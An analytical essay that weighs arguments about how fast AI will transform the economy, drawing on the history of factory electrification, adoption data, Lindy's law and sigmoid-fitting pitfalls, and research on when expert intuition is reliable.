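Users can be slow to adopt even products that work. "Against Predictive Optimization", a paper by Arvind Narayanan, Sayash Kapoor and their colleagues, lists about 50 ways in which organisations use machine learning to predict what individuals will do, such as whether a defendant will reoffend. Most of the organisations were using statistical techniques that were decades old. Safety was a major reason, because a simple model is easier to check.

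Individual habits change predictably, but reforming an institution can take almost any length of time. In a later guide in their newsletter, also called AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of air traffic control, which still relies on mid-twentieth-century technology although the drawbacks are obvious. Slow adoption also delays improvements to the technology, because developers learn what a product gets wrong by watching people use it.

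Interest in the essay rose in 2025 after OpenAI's GPT-5 model disappointed people, but the guide says that anyone persuaded by the disappointing release had probably misunderstood the argument. Its authors expect slow effects even if capabilities keep advancing rapidly, so neither a poor release nor a breakthrough should change how credible their view is. They describe what they consider the median outcome and attach no probabilities to it. Asked about 2027, they said it would look much like 2025, but they decline to describe 2035 or 2045.

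*AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026), a critique of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay, concedes that they are probably closer to right than wrong about whether the labour market will be unrecognisable in 2035. It objects that slow adoption is evidence about institutions and says very little about how far the change will eventually go. The concession matters more than the objection for a ten-year forecast, but less for a fifty-year one.

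### How factories came to use electricity

The best-known precedent comes from Paul David, an economic historian at Stanford. In *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990), he wanted to explain why productivity was growing so slowly when microelectronics and other inventions were arriving so fast. He thought economists had forgotten a similar period a century earlier.

Electric light bulbs were available by 1879, and David dates the first central generating stations, in New York and London, to 1881. According to the BBC's *Why didn't electricity immediately change manufacturing?*, electric motors were driving factory machinery about two years later. Yet in 1900 they supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories. Devine (1983) estimates that steam engines still supplied around 80%. Electricity took about two more decades to supply half.

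Much of the delay came from the way factories were built. In a steam-powered factory, one huge engine turned a steel shaft that ran the length of the building, and belts carried power from the shaft to the machines. Owners built their factories on several floors around the engine, and all the belts ran at the same speed, according to the History News Network. Owners who replaced the steam engine with one large electric motor gained little because they kept the same shaft, belts and floors.

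The large gains came from "unit drive", in which each machine has its own motor. *The Dynamo, the Computer, and ChatGPT*, an article in the newsletter Faster, Please!, dates that change to the 1920s. Owners could arrange machines in the order of the work instead of by their distance from the shaft. They could also put up lighter buildings, stop one machine for repairs while the others kept running, and store fewer half-finished goods. Managers had to work out the new arrangement by experiment, and they had to hire and train differently because workers had more autonomy. David adds that it was often unprofitable to scrap a steam-powered plant that still worked.

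Productivity growth in American manufacturing accelerated only after the First World War, about forty years after the first electric power stations opened. The economist John Kendrick estimated that total factor productivity, which is output relative to the labour and capital used, rose over the 1920s by about 76% in manufacturing (roughly 5.8% a year) and 22% in the private economy as a whole (roughly 2.0% a year).

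This history supports the expectation of slow change, but an observer in 1900 who saw no effect on productivity and concluded there would never be much of one would have been badly wrong by 1929. When the effect came, it changed manufacturing within a decade.

Under different conditions, the forty-year delay could also have been longer or shorter, so it need not apply to other important inventions. David and Wright, in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, reject a purely technological explanation of the 1920s productivity surge and compare the United States with Britain to separate what was general about electrification from what was local. American factories were also changing their management methods, in an unusual labour market and a favourable economy. David (1989), in an earlier version of his argument, warned that the comparison between dynamos and computers would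 have many limitations if taken too literally.

The economist Paul Krugman thinks electrification is a good precedent, because it helped economists understand and predict the delayed benefits of information technology. But he would give equal weight to the boom after the Second World War, which happened without radical new technologies, and to the productivity boom of the 1990s and 2000s, which ended disappointingly early. Together, these episodes give forecasters reason to doubt that inventions raise measured productivity on any regular schedule.

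### Counting users and counting hours

People who expect AI to spread quickly often cite how fast individuals took up chatbots. ChatGPT reached 100 million users in about two months, and by August 2024, less than two years after its release, 40% of American adults had used some form of generative AI. Personal computers reached only 20% of adults three years after their first mass-market release.

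Narayanan and Kapoor reply that "deployment is not diffusion". A company can give hundreds of millions of people access to a new ability overnight, but those people still have to find a use for it. ChatGPT apparently took another year to go from 100 million to 200 million users. Almost a year after OpenAI released "thinking" models, which reason at length before answering, fewer than 1% of ChatGPT's users chose them on any given day. Surveys of professions can mislead in the same way. The American Medical Association found that most doctors used AI, but many of those uses were modest, such as transcribing dictated notes. Only about 12% asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% the year before.

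The survey behind the 40% figure also estimated that generative AI assisted only 0.5% to 3.5% of all working hours and raised labour productivity by 0.125 to 0.875 percentage points. Dividing the second range by the first shows that workers produced about 25% more in an assisted hour than in an unassisted one. If AI had assisted every working hour with the same effect, productivity would have risen by 25%. That rise would add about 2.3 percentage points a year to growth if spread over ten years, and only about 0.7 if spread over thirty. Even rapid adoption of the AI of 2024 would therefore have fallen well short of explosive growth, so a transformation requires much more useful systems as well.

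*AI is Not Normal Technology* disputes these comparisons, arguing that AI is more like search engines, social media and smartphones, which took years rather than decades to catch on, than personal computers. It adds that a survey of adults leaves out firms that build AI into their own software and probably misses the heaviest individual users. A reader of *AI as Normal Technology* similarly points out that AI companies' revenue has grown about as fast as any on record. Revenue is harder to dismiss than a count of accounts, since customers have to pay. But the same reader admits that it is an imperfect measure, because people may pay for a product they seldom use and newer models generate more billable text for the same request.

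Electrification gives a rough idea of how much the speed of adoption matters. Between about 1900 and 1920, electricity went from 5% of factory power to 50%. The odds that a given unit of power was electric therefore rose from 1:19 to 1:1, doubling a little more often than every five years. If AI's share of working hours followed the same curve from August 2024, it would pass half in about 2047 from a starting share of 3.5%, or in about 2060 from 0.5%. If adoption were three times as fast, the dates would be 2032 and 2036. Most of the disagreement about a ten-year forecast falls between those two sets of dates.

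The wider economy has so far looked ordinary. Thompson (2026), in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, wrote three and a half years after ChatGPT's release that American economic growth was average and unemployment was below 5%. He noted that radiologists' employment and wages were still rising. In 2016 the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton had called it "completely obvious" that machines would do better than radiologists within five years, and advised against training any more. Narayanan finds it telling that nobody has explained the continuing demand for radiologists by identifying a skill at which they beat AI. He suggests that a job may be more than a bundle of tasks.

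Radiology is good evidence that a capable machine needn't displace a profession quickly. Economy-wide figures are weaker evidence, because growth can look ordinary until shortly before a transformation. Faster, Please! points out that a useful invention can seem to reduce productivity at first, because firms spend money and time learning to use it before it increases their output.

### Can a society move faster when it has to?

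Societies can change quickly in an emergency. American car makers stopped producing civilian cars in early 1942, after the country entered the war, and within months they were making military equipment. During the Covid-19 pandemic in 2020, many office workers switched to working from home within weeks. If institutions can change this quickly, their usual pace may reflect a lack of urgency more than a limit on what they can do.

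In both cases, though, governments could order much of the change, and people mostly relied on tools that already existed. Urgency helps less when nobody yet knows what to do. If a government had ordered every factory to electrify in 1900, many would have attached electric motors to their old steel shafts.

Narayanan and Kapoor consider rapid change unlikely, but they write in their guide that human and political choices could bring it about, along with other radically different futures. They leave military AI out of their analysis because it involves secret capabilities and needs a study of its own. That is a serious gap for a forecaster, since governments have changed most quickly under military pressure.

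### AI that does AI research

A more direct challenge comes from people who expect AI to automate AI research. A hospital has to satisfy regulators, doctors and patients before it relies on a new system, but an AI company can use one in its own research immediately. If each model helps build a better one, progress could accelerate inside a few companies while the rest of society adopts very little. Thompson reports that Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, gives this kind of self-improvement a 60% chance of arriving by 2028.

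Products may also become quicker to build. Narayanan and Kapoor argued in 2025 that general methods had not removed the need to write a product's ordinary code by hand, and gave social media recommendation systems as an example. According to the 2026 critique, that claim is already false, because Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, has written about 90% of its own code. If so, at least part of the second stage has already become faster.

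Suppose a technology takes five years to invent, five to develop into a product, and twenty for society to adopt and adapt to. If AI made invention instantaneous, the total would fall from thirty years to twenty-five. If AI also made product development instantaneous, the total would still be twenty years. Reducing it to ten would require society to adopt and adapt in half the time.

The guide gives essentially this answer. It argues that self-improving AI would not lead to superintelligence, because the obstacles to building and using powerful systems lie largely outside the systems, and better technical design cannot remove them. It also says that the field was nowhere near self-improvement in 2025, but its argument does not depend on that. A footnote admits that the guide's view is more likely to be wrong if self-improvement is achieved.

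One of those outside obstacles would also slow the research. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that anyone can develop the most useful kinds of AI entirely in a laboratory. Narayanan writes in his slides that AI has finished learning from the internet and now has to learn by doing. Organisations rely on unwritten knowledge, and they may be unwilling or legally unable to share what they have recorded, so AI would have to learn separately in each industry, and sometimes in each firm. Going beyond existing human knowledge would often require experiments on people or institutions, such as drug trials or changes in economic policy, which societies are unlikely to let AI companies speed up at will.

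In Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life*, the technology writer Steve Newman expects someone who forecasts rapid change to reply that programming is easier to learn in a laboratory than most work. An AI that became extremely good at it, they would argue, might acquire general skills, such as planning, that carried over to other jobs with little feedback. *AI is Not Normal Technology* adds cases where machines have far surpassed earlier human results. Protein structure prediction had stalled at about 40% accuracy before the program AlphaFold reached about 90%. Other systems have proved theorems that mathematicians had been unable to prove for years.

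These successes came in fields where a computer or an experiment can check the answer. They are strong evidence against a general ceiling on machine ability, but weaker evidence about work such as managing a hospital, where the results of a decision may take years to appear and may still be disputed. The two sides would predict different results if an AI trained mainly on programming and mathematics started work in an ordinary office. If it needed only a few days of instruction, as a capable new employee might, learning from real-world use would cause only a minor delay. If every office had to correct it for years, Narayanan and Kapoor would be largely right.

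### AI that does the work of adoption

Unlike the dynamo, a sufficiently capable AI system might be able to do much of the work of reorganising a firm around itself, by studying how the firm works, rewriting its software and training its staff. Newman suggests that AI could instead adapt itself to existing jobs, so that firms would have less to reorganise. Either would shorten the stages of adoption that took longest for electricity.

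Narayanan's own predictions make this reply harder to dismiss. *Is "AI as Normal Technology" a misnomer?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes an interview in which he seems to predict that chief executives will hand most or all of their big decisions to AI. Its author thinks such systems would have to reason much as people do, and wonders how anyone could call them normal. Systems trusted to run a company could presumably also plan how the company should adopt AI.

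Narayanan and Kapoor answer that more intelligence won't remove many of the obstacles. They repeatedly find that AI speeds up steps that earlier technology had already made fast, while the slowest step depends on regulation or some other outside constraint. In law, both sides of a dispute can use AI to produce more arguments, which increases the work without necessarily improving the result. A hospital is still legally liable for mistakes even if an AI system wrote its plan for using AI.

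Newman points out that not every organisation has to change. A start-up, a lightly regulated country or a company willing to ignore the rules, as Uber ignored taxi laws, could adopt AI first and take business from slower competitors. This seems the most plausible way for adoption to speed up, because it replaces old institutions instead of persuading them to change. But adoption could still be slow. An entrepreneur building a new factory in 1905 could design it around electric motors, yet steam power remained more common for years. Safety rules and customers' caution would also slow newcomers in fields such as medicine.

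Some effects of a technology don't depend on institutions adopting it. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) accept that an attacker can do harm without first going through slow organisational change. Their argument about misuse depends instead on whether AI helps defenders as much as attackers and on how well society prepares. Social inertia is therefore a reason to expect slow productivity growth but not a slow arrival of harmful uses.

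### What would count against the inertia view

A commenter at AI as Normal Technology asks what evidence would refute the thesis if both slow and fast diffusion can count as normal. The question is fair. Narayanan and Kapoor's central claim is that AI affects society only through a long chain of causes, and that its benefits and risks arise when people deploy it. They themselves call this claim very weak and almost tautological. Someone could accept it and still expect the chain to play out in three years.

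The essay does make some testable predictions, such as that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people, especially teams with simple tools, at forecasting geopolitical events or at persuading others to act against their own interests. *AI is Not Normal Technology* describes these predictions as already falsified or soon to be. But they are about how capable AI can become, so the argument from slow adoption would still hold if both failed.

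Narayanan and Kapoor come closer to testing the economic argument with their plans for the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a project that evaluates AI systems able to carry out tasks on their own. They want it to detect when such systems become capable enough to transform work in a particular field. They say that crossing this threshold would test their claims about non-technological barriers much more severely. If the field then changed within a year or two, the barriers would have been weaker than they thought, but if little happened for a decade, the barriers would be real. They accept this kind of evidence in principle, but they have not said how fast adoption would have to be for them to give up the thesis.

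A forecaster can test the inertia view by setting a number in advance. If AI assisted 3.5% of American working hours in August 2024 and spread at the pace of factory electrification, the share would be about 7% in August 2029. At three times that pace, it would be about 25%. A result near 25% would be strong evidence that AI is not following the pattern of electrification, especially if productivity was rising too. A result near 7% would support the inertia view, though a forecaster who expects systems to improve greatly after 2029 could still expect a later surge.

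## The case for following the trend

People who extrapolate trends usually predict specific amounts by specific dates. METR's trend, for example, implied a time horizon of somewhat less than 20 hours by December 2026. If the best model that month managed only eight hours, the extrapolator would know how far off they were and could revise the doubling time. If someone predicted only that the curve would level off eventually, no result in December could prove them wrong.

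Scott Alexander's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* (2026) argues against that second kind of forecast. A sigmoid is an S-shaped curve that begins almost exponentially and then slows as it approaches a ceiling. Alexander accepts that every exponential trend eventually becomes one, because no process can grow forever. His example is the airspeed record. Three or four generations of engine raised the record, and each generation improved until it reached its limits. The record has stayed at about 3,500 km/h because nobody had enough reason to pay for another generation.

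Alexander objects that a trend needn't bend at the moment somebody analyses it. United Nations demographers repeatedly projected that falling birth rates would soon flatten out, but the rates kept falling. He makes the same complaint about forecasts of solar power and about the preprint on METR's curve. He picked these cases because they were embarrassing, so they show that people make this mistake but not how often. A fair count would also include the trends that stopped when sceptics said they would.

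Extrapolators can also avoid being proved wrong, by fitting a new curve after every missed forecast. Sceptics can make testable forecasts just as easily, for example that the time horizon will still be below 40 hours at the end of 2027.

### Dismissing a forecast as absurd

The absurdity heuristic is the habit of judging a claim improbable because it doesn't resemble what normally happens. Yudkowsky's *Absurdity Heuristic, Absurdity Bias* accepts that it often works, since most objects don't fall upward, but it fails for helium balloons. Anyone who can calculate a balloon's lift should trust the calculation, even if the result looks odd. People also err when they reject careful studies because the findings sound silly, and when they judge a distant period by what seems normal now. In 1913, the radio pioneer Lee de Forest was accused of fraud for selling shares on the promise that the human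 voice would cross the Atlantic before many years.

Yudkowsky concludes that over the last few centuries, people who called forecasts absurd did worse than if they had said "I don't know". A commenter replies that Yudkowsky picked absurd-sounding things that happened and left out those that didn't. The commenter remembers a list of predictions from 1900, perhaps half of which came true or nearly did.

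Whether Yudkowsky's claim holds depends on how often absurd-sounding predictions come true. Suppose three forecasters give every such prediction a 1%, 10% and 50% chance respectively, and each is scored by the logarithm of the probability they gave to what actually happened. The 1% forecaster does worse than the 50% forecaster only if more than about 15% of the predictions come true, which seems high for all the strange predictions people make. But the 1% forecaster does worse than the 10% forecaster if more than about 4% come true. Yudkowsky's claim is therefore probably too strong, but sounding absurd is still a poor reason to give a forecast a chance of 1% or less.

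His balloon analogy supports extrapolation less than it seems to. Physicists know why balloons rise and can calculate how high they will go, but a doubling time is a pattern in past data, and nobody has derived it from anything as secure as the laws of buoyancy.

### Lindy's law

Alexander recommends Lindy's law when a forecaster knows only how long a trend has lasted. Lindy's law is the rule of thumb that something of unknown lifespan will last about as long again as it has lasted so far.

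The physicist J. Richard Gott set out the usual derivation in *Implications of the Copernican principle for our future prospects* (1993). Let a trend have lasted *t* years out of an unknown total of *T*. If the forecaster has come across it at a random moment in its life, the fraction already over, *t*/*T*, is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. The trend will last at least *s* more years if *T* is at least *t* + *s*, which means that the fraction already over is at most *t*/(*t* + *s*). So:

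chance of lasting *s* more years = *t*/(*t* + *s*)

Alexander says most people date the present era of AI progress from 2019, which makes the trend about seven years old. It has a 7/9, or 78%, chance of lasting two more years and a 22% chance of stopping before then. "Stopping" here means any change in the trend, including a speedup.

The answer depends heavily on the starting date. Alexander counts from the last time the trend changed shape, and METR's data suggested that the pace might have sped up in 2024. A forecaster who believes it did should treat the trend as two years old.

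| Further years | Chance of lasting that long if the trend began in 2019 | Chance if it began in 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 78% | 50% |
| 3 | 70% | 40% |
| 5 | 58% | 29% |
| 10 | 41% | 17% |

The argument for transformation requires the time horizon to keep growing at its current rate for another three to five years. Lindy's law implies a 29% to 70% chance of that, without accounting for whether firms will adopt the results.

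*Predicting future duration from present age* (Caves, 2008) explains a flaw in Gott's derivation. If someone picks a trend at random without knowing its age, there is an even chance that it is in the first half of its life. But a trend known to be seven years old doesn't necessarily have an even chance of reaching fourteen, because seven years may be young or old for a trend of that kind.

To make the point, Caves listed the 24 dogs belonging to people in his university department. Six were over ten years old, and by Gott's formula each had an even chance of living to twice its age. For each of the six, Caves offered to bet Gott $1,000, at odds of two to one in Gott's favour, that the dog would not live that long. Gott declined, saying that he didn't bet and that his rule applied to a dog picked at random from the whole list. All six dogs had died by 2008, and Caves would have won $6,000.

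Ord (2023), in *The Lindy Effect*, offers a derivation that suits trends better. Suppose a trend faces a constant risk of ending, *k* per year, but nobody knows how large *k* is. For any given *k*, the chance of lasting *t* years is e^(−*kt*). If every value of *k* between zero and some maximum *K* is equally likely, the average of those chances is

S(*t*) = (1 − e^(−*Kt*)) ÷ *Kt*

Once *t* is long, this is very close to 1/(*Kt*). The chance that a trend which has lasted *t* years will last *s* more is S(*t* + *s*) divided by S(*t*), and the *K*s cancel to leave *t*/(*t* + *s*) again. Each year the trend survives makes high values of *k* harder to believe, but the trend itself doesn't become sturdier.

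The 22% figure also depends on the risk being constant. Ord shows that if the risk instead rises in proportion to the trend's age, with its scale still unknown, the chance of survival is the square of the earlier figure. The seven-year-old trend then has a 60% chance of lasting two more years, so the chance of it stopping rises from 22% to 40%. A rising risk is plausible for a trend that needs ever larger inputs. The squared formula also applies if "about as long again" refers to the mean remaining life. In the version that gives 22%, seven years is the median remaining life and the mean is infinite.

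### When knowledge overrides the rule

In *How to Predict Future Duration from Present Age*, Bradley Monton and Brian Kierland defend Lindy-style reasoning for people who know very little. They imagine a visitor who knows nothing about geysers and finds two of them erupting. According to signs, one began a few minutes ago and the other has been going for years. The visitor would be surprised if the second stopped just then, but not if the first did. The philosopher Elliott Sober thinks that somebody with no data on geysers should make no prediction at all. His position is consistent, but few people who had read the signs could avoid making a prediction.

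Anyone who knows more should use what they know. Monton and Kierland note that a lecturer who passes a colleague's classroom knows when the class will end and doesn't need a formula to predict it. They add that wedding guests shouldn't predict that the marriage will last only minutes just because it is minutes old. The guests were invited to see it begin, so they didn't arrive at a random moment, and they know roughly how long marriages last. People don't come across technological trends at random moments either, because they tend to plot a trend once it has become impressive. This weakens Gott's version of the argument.

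Caves thinks Gott's formula is the best available only when nobody can identify a relevant time scale. Ord largely agrees, and says that Gott's argument depends on knowing "exactly nothing" about a phenomenon beyond its present age.

Gott tested his formula with some success. According to Ord, 44 plays were running in New York when one of Gott's papers appeared, and all 42 that had closed by 2016 did so within his 95% range. But that range runs from 1/39 of the present age to 39 times it. For a seven-year-old trend, that means about nine weeks to 273 years, which is almost certain to be right but of little help to anyone planning for the next decade.

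### Why early data cannot locate a ceiling

A sceptic might hope to do better than Lindy's law by fitting a sigmoid to the data and reading off the ceiling. Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues (2021), in *Sigmoids behaving badly*, explain why this usually fails. The standard sigmoid is the logistic curve, which satisfies

growth per year = *k* × *y* × (1 − *y*/*L*)

where *y* is the present level, *L* is the ceiling and *k* is the growth rate while the ceiling is still far away. When *y* is small compared with *L*, the bracket is close to 1 and the curve is almost exponential. The ceiling has hardly any effect on the early data, so the early data contain hardly any information about it.

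The table compares an exponential curve with two logistic curves. All three start at 1 with the same *k*.

| Exponential | Logistic with ceiling 100 | Logistic with ceiling 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 9.2 | 9.9 |
| 100 | 50 | 91 |
| 1,000 | 91 | 500 |

When the exponential reaches 10, the two logistic curves differ by about 8%, although one ceiling is ten times the other. A 10% measurement error would hide this difference. The gap becomes obvious only when the lower curve is already halfway to its ceiling, and by then a forecast is no longer needed.

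Real processes can be even harder to forecast, because growth may not slow in the smooth way the logistic equation assumes. Sandberg and colleagues describe a curve that is exactly exponential until it reaches half its ceiling. Even infinitely many perfect measurements before that point would reveal nothing about where the ceiling is. They give the spread of a new product as a realistic case. If enthusiasts buy first and behave differently from everyone else, the early purchases give no indication of how many people will eventually want it.

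Fitted sigmoids also tend to place the turning point too close to the present and the ceiling too low, at around twice the current level. Researchers who fitted such a curve to Covid-19 cases in July 2020 predicted about 14 million infections worldwide in total, but by September 2021 the number was at least ten times higher. Forecasters who apply similar curves to oil production have predicted an imminent global peak for decades. This bias might explain some of the premature forecasts Alexander collected. Sandberg and colleagues suggest treating an early estimate of the ceiling as a lower bound in many cases.

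A good exponential fit is not evidence that the ceiling is far away. If the data fit a curve with a ceiling of 100 about as well as one with a ceiling of 1,000, they also fit endless growth about as well.

The timing also depends only weakly on the height of the ceiling. Raising the ceiling tenfold delays the halfway point by about 3.3 doublings, which is 13 months if each doubling takes four months and 23 months if each takes seven. On a logistic curve with a ceiling at 800 times the starting level, the 400-fold increase that the argument for transformation requires would take just one doubling time longer than on an exponential. A sceptic who invokes a ceiling therefore has to explain why it lies below about 400 times the starting level.

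### Other ways extrapolation goes wrong

The choice of metric can create a trend or conceal one. Scores on a test with a maximum of 100% must flatten as they approach it, even if the underlying ability keeps growing just as fast. Scores near zero can also mislead. Erdil points out that if researchers had good tests of remote office work and robotics, current systems would do so badly on them that extrapolating in a straight line might put success decades or centuries away. METR's time horizon has no fixed maximum, but its trend changes with the choice of tasks.

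Extrapolators also have to predict beyond the measured range. When the models METR tested could do five-hour tasks, nobody had observed a system doing a year of work, and long projects may differ in kind from short ones. For example, a worker on a year-long project has to notice when the project's goals have changed, which is seldom necessary in an afternoon's work.

Growth usually depends on inputs that can't keep growing at the same rate. If an industry already spends 1% of world output and doubles its spending every year, it would be spending all of world output in less than seven years. The trend would have to slow before then unless each dollar began to achieve more. This is a good reason to doubt that a particular source of growth will last, but new sources sometimes replace old ones. An expert on propellers could have been right about their limits and wrong about the airspeed record,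 because jets took over. A replacement can also arrive late or not at all, as happened after the last generation of engines.

A forecaster can extrapolate a measured quantity correctly and still be wrong about its effects. Airliners still cruise at about 900 km/h, roughly a quarter of the air speed record. Someone who predicted the record perfectly but assumed passengers would soon fly at similar speeds would have been badly wrong, because airlines had to consider fuel, noise and ticket prices. Inferring economic growth from time horizons takes at least as large a leap, and METR's data don't measure the link between them.

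### Forecasting from the causes of a trend

Curve fitting is mainly for people who don't understand the process behind the curve, and Alexander himself thinks it's better to understand the process. Someone who knows how quickly a disease spreads, how likely patients are to recover and how many people can catch it needn't guess where the curve will bend. In 500 simulated runs, Sandberg and colleagues estimated a curve's ceiling from five noisy measurements of its early part. The true ceiling was 1, and their estimates averaged 0.88 when they had to infer the growth rate and 1.04 when they knew it. However, they had ruled out ceilings above 2 beforehand, and single estimates were much less reliable than the averages.

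Erdil argues that forecasters who start from what AI can currently do have underestimated what it would later do. In 2013, Carl Frey and Michael Osborne expected computers to be useful mainly where a programmer could write rules for every contingency. Systems then learned to do many tasks without such rules. Later in the decade, a popular book described AI as a technology for making predictions cheaper, and AI systems were soon generating text and images.

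Erdil makes the same criticism of economist Daron Acemoglu's estimate that AI would raise output by only about 0.7% over ten years. Acemoglu took the roughly 20% of work, measured by wages, that language models could affect and assumed that automating 23% of it would be worthwhile. That leaves 4.6% of work, and cutting its cost by about 15% saves roughly 0.7%. Erdil considers this a reasonable estimate for a better version of 2024's language models, but objects that systems ten years later will probably do many things those models couldn't do at all.

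Erdil thinks extrapolation is often the more reliable method for predicting how fast AI will improve at tasks it can already do to some extent, including the tasks METR measures. For tasks that AI can't yet do, he prefers to reason from the human brain. The brain performs roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second, which adds up to about 10²⁴ by the age of thirty, and the largest AI systems already use more computation than that in training. On most tasks they also have as much data as a person sees, but on Erdil's account they lack a learning algorithm as good as the brain's.

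To estimate when developers will find one, Erdil asks how much computation the search might need. The minimum is what they have already used, between 10²⁶ and 10³⁰ operations, and the maximum is about 10⁴⁵, his upper limit for what evolution could have used. He treats every power of ten in that range as equally likely. If total computation grows a thousandfold by 2030, it will cover three of the 15 to 19 remaining powers of ten, which gives a 16% to 20% chance of finding one by then. He halves the higher figure to 10% to allow for errors in the model, then argues that the real chance is significantly higher because developers can make up for a worse algorithm with more computation.

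This calculation relies on two of the assumptions it was meant to avoid. The thousandfold growth in computation is an extrapolated trend, and spreading the probability evenly over powers of ten is an assumption of ignorance, much like the one behind Lindy's law. If the search required more computation than the middle of the range, the chance of completing it by 2030 would be zero instead of 20%. Reasoning from causes works better than extrapolating a trend when somebody has measured the causes, as engineers have for jet engines, but nobody has measured how hard it is to find an algorithm as good as the brain's. Erdil's argument is a good reason not to assume that future AI will resemble today's, though it gives weaker support for any particular date.

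### Who has to prove what

Alexander puts the burden of proof on people who claim that AI will never reach some alarming level. If they have a model of AI progress, they should show it, and it should account for the growth of data centres and the improvement of algorithms. If they treat AI as a mystery, they should explain why they don't use Lindy's law.

That is a fair demand to make of someone who says "never", but most sceptics need a much weaker claim. By Alexander's own rule, a seven-year-old trend has an even chance of changing within seven years, so expecting it to slow in that time isn't far from the default. Someone whose argument needs the trend to last ten more years is relying on a 41% chance, and seems to have at least as much to prove as the sceptic.

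Lindy's law also supports expecting ordinary economic growth. If rich economies had grown at about the same pace for 150 years, the formula would give that pattern a 94% chance of lasting another ten. Steady growth and AI progress could both continue, since AI might improve quickly without changing growth much. But anyone who extrapolates AI's progress and expects it to end the older pattern has to explain why the newer trend is the better guide.

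Forecasters also have a reasonable case for a weak prior towards early levelling-off. Lindy's law gives some weight to futures that are physically or economically impossible, and ten more years of four-month doublings, to which it assigns a 41% probability, may be one of them. If a forecaster rules that out and rescales the remaining probabilities to total 100%, the chance that the trend changes within two years rises from 22% to 38%, and within five years from 42% to 71%. With a seven-month doubling time, ten years would bring about 145,000-fold growth, which is harder to call impossible, so the adjustment should be smaller.

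The prior should stay weak because new sources of growth can replace exhausted ones and people who fit sigmoids tend to predict the turning point too early. Evidence about a specific constraint should count for much more. Alexander reports that forecasters who study AI's inputs in detail think developers can keep scaling up at the current rate for another few years, largely by building more data centres. If they are right, their estimate is a better guide to those years than the age of the trend. If construction were about to stop for lack of money or electricity, that would be a much better reason to expect a slowdown than the fact that all exponentials end.

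## When does a feeling about the pace of change carry information?

Forecasters can rarely measure every constraint on a technology, so they fill the gaps with their intuition about how fast things usually change. Defenders of common sense treat that intuition as evidence, while extrapolators tend to attribute it to a failure of imagination. Psychologists have long argued about the broader question of when to trust a professional's hunch.

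### What makes a hunch reliable

In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein report that they expected to disagree when they compared their views on intuition, but mostly agreed. Klein had spent much of his career studying experts with remarkable hunches, while Kahneman had spent much of his showing how often hunches go wrong.

Kahneman and Klein's "Conditions for Intuitive Expertise" treats a skilled hunch as a kind of recognition. Something in the situation matches past cases, and the expert remembers what happened in them. Nurses in a neonatal intensive care unit, for example, could tell that a baby was developing a dangerous infection before the blood test came back positive. At first they couldn't say how they knew. Researchers asked them about particular babies and pieced together the signs the nurses had used, some of which were missing from the medical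 literature.

People can develop reliable intuitions only in a regular environment, where the same signs tend to precede the same outcomes, and only with long practice and quick, clear feedback. Nurses have both. Stock pickers get plenty of feedback but can learn little from it, because if public information revealed which shares would rise, their prices would already have risen. Feedback can also teach the wrong lesson. One early twentieth-century doctor often sensed which patients were about to develop typhoid, but his predictions came true because he infected the patients himself by feeling their tongues with unwashed hands.

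Confidence is a poor guide to whether somebody has met these conditions. Kahneman once assessed candidates for officer training in the Israeli army and felt sure he could tell how each would perform. The training school's results showed that his assessments were almost worthless, but he felt just as sure afterwards.

### A hospital, an economy and the world

Suppose a hospital asks the person who has managed its software for twenty years how long a new scheduling program will take to reach every ward. The manager has seen dozens of programs introduced and usually learned within a year or two how each one went. The same signs probably recur, such as whether the doctors wanted the program and how many departments had to approve it. The manager's hunch therefore meets both conditions reasonably well.

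It may not extend to every kind of software, though. Kahneman and Klein think most professionals have "fractionated expertise": real skill at some of their tasks and little at others that look similar. An auditor may be good at checking unpaid invoices but bad at sensing fraud. The manager has experience with tools that people had to learn to use, which is a weaker guide to a system that could do a doctor's work or train the staff itself.

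An economist's feeling about how fast a national economy will reorganise is less reliable. Electrification took about forty years to raise productivity in American factories, so a career might contain only one such episode, with effects that are hard to separate from those of wars, recessions and changes of policy. The economist may be skilled at forecasting the next quarter and feel equally sure about the next thirty years, where feedback is late and hard to interpret.

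Past growth figures are more useful here than a feeling. Kahneman and Klein cite a review of 136 studies, mostly in medicine and clinical psychology, that compared expert judgement with mechanical methods such as statistical formulas. The mechanical methods did better in 63 studies, the experts did better in eight, and the rest showed no difference. Formulas have an advantage when the available cues are weak, partly because a formula applies the cues in the same way every time. But a formula needs similar past cases to draw on, and it needs conditions that are unlikely to change. People who expect a transformation think conditions are likely to change, and an economist's feeling can't settle whether they are right.

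A feeling about the pace of change carries information when there are reliable signs of what comes next and people have seen enough cases to learn them. Neither condition holds for an unprecedented technology that might transform the world, because nobody has lived through several industrial revolutions. Kahneman and Klein think long-term political forecasts have almost no such signs to learn from, since experts have done no better at them than newspaper readers. Technology may well be more regular than politics, but forecasters would have to find that regularity by measuring it, because they haven't seen enough cases to develop a feeling for it.

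A forecaster who starts from the growth record and gives a transformation a 5% chance therefore shouldn't cut that to 1% because the idea feels wrong, or raise it because the world feels as if it is about to change. They would do better to ask people with relevant experience about parts of the question. A hospital manager can say how long approval takes, and an engineer can say how long it takes to connect a data centre to the grid.

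### Experiments on exponential growth

Extrapolators often blame disbelief on exponential growth bias, the tendency to underestimate anything that keeps multiplying by the same factor. In 1975 the psychologists Wagenaar and Sagaria showed people the beginning of a series that grew about 2.7-fold each year from 1970, and asked what it would reach in 1979. The correct answer was about 22,000. According to Teichman and Zamir's (2022) summary, 90% of participants gave less than half the correct answer, and two thirds gave less than a tenth.

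The participants seemed to understand that the series grew by multiplication. According to *Extrapolation of exponential time series is not enhanced by having more data*, a follow-up from 1978, they continued it at a constant percentage rate that was far too low. If the true growth factor is e^*b*, they behaved as if it were e^(*βb*), with *β* typically below 0.2. The table applies a *β* of 0.2 to a five-hour time horizon that doubles every four months.

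| Years from now | Actual continuation of the trend | What a person with *β* = 0.2 would expect |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 hours | 5 hours |
| 1 | 40 hours | about 8 hours |
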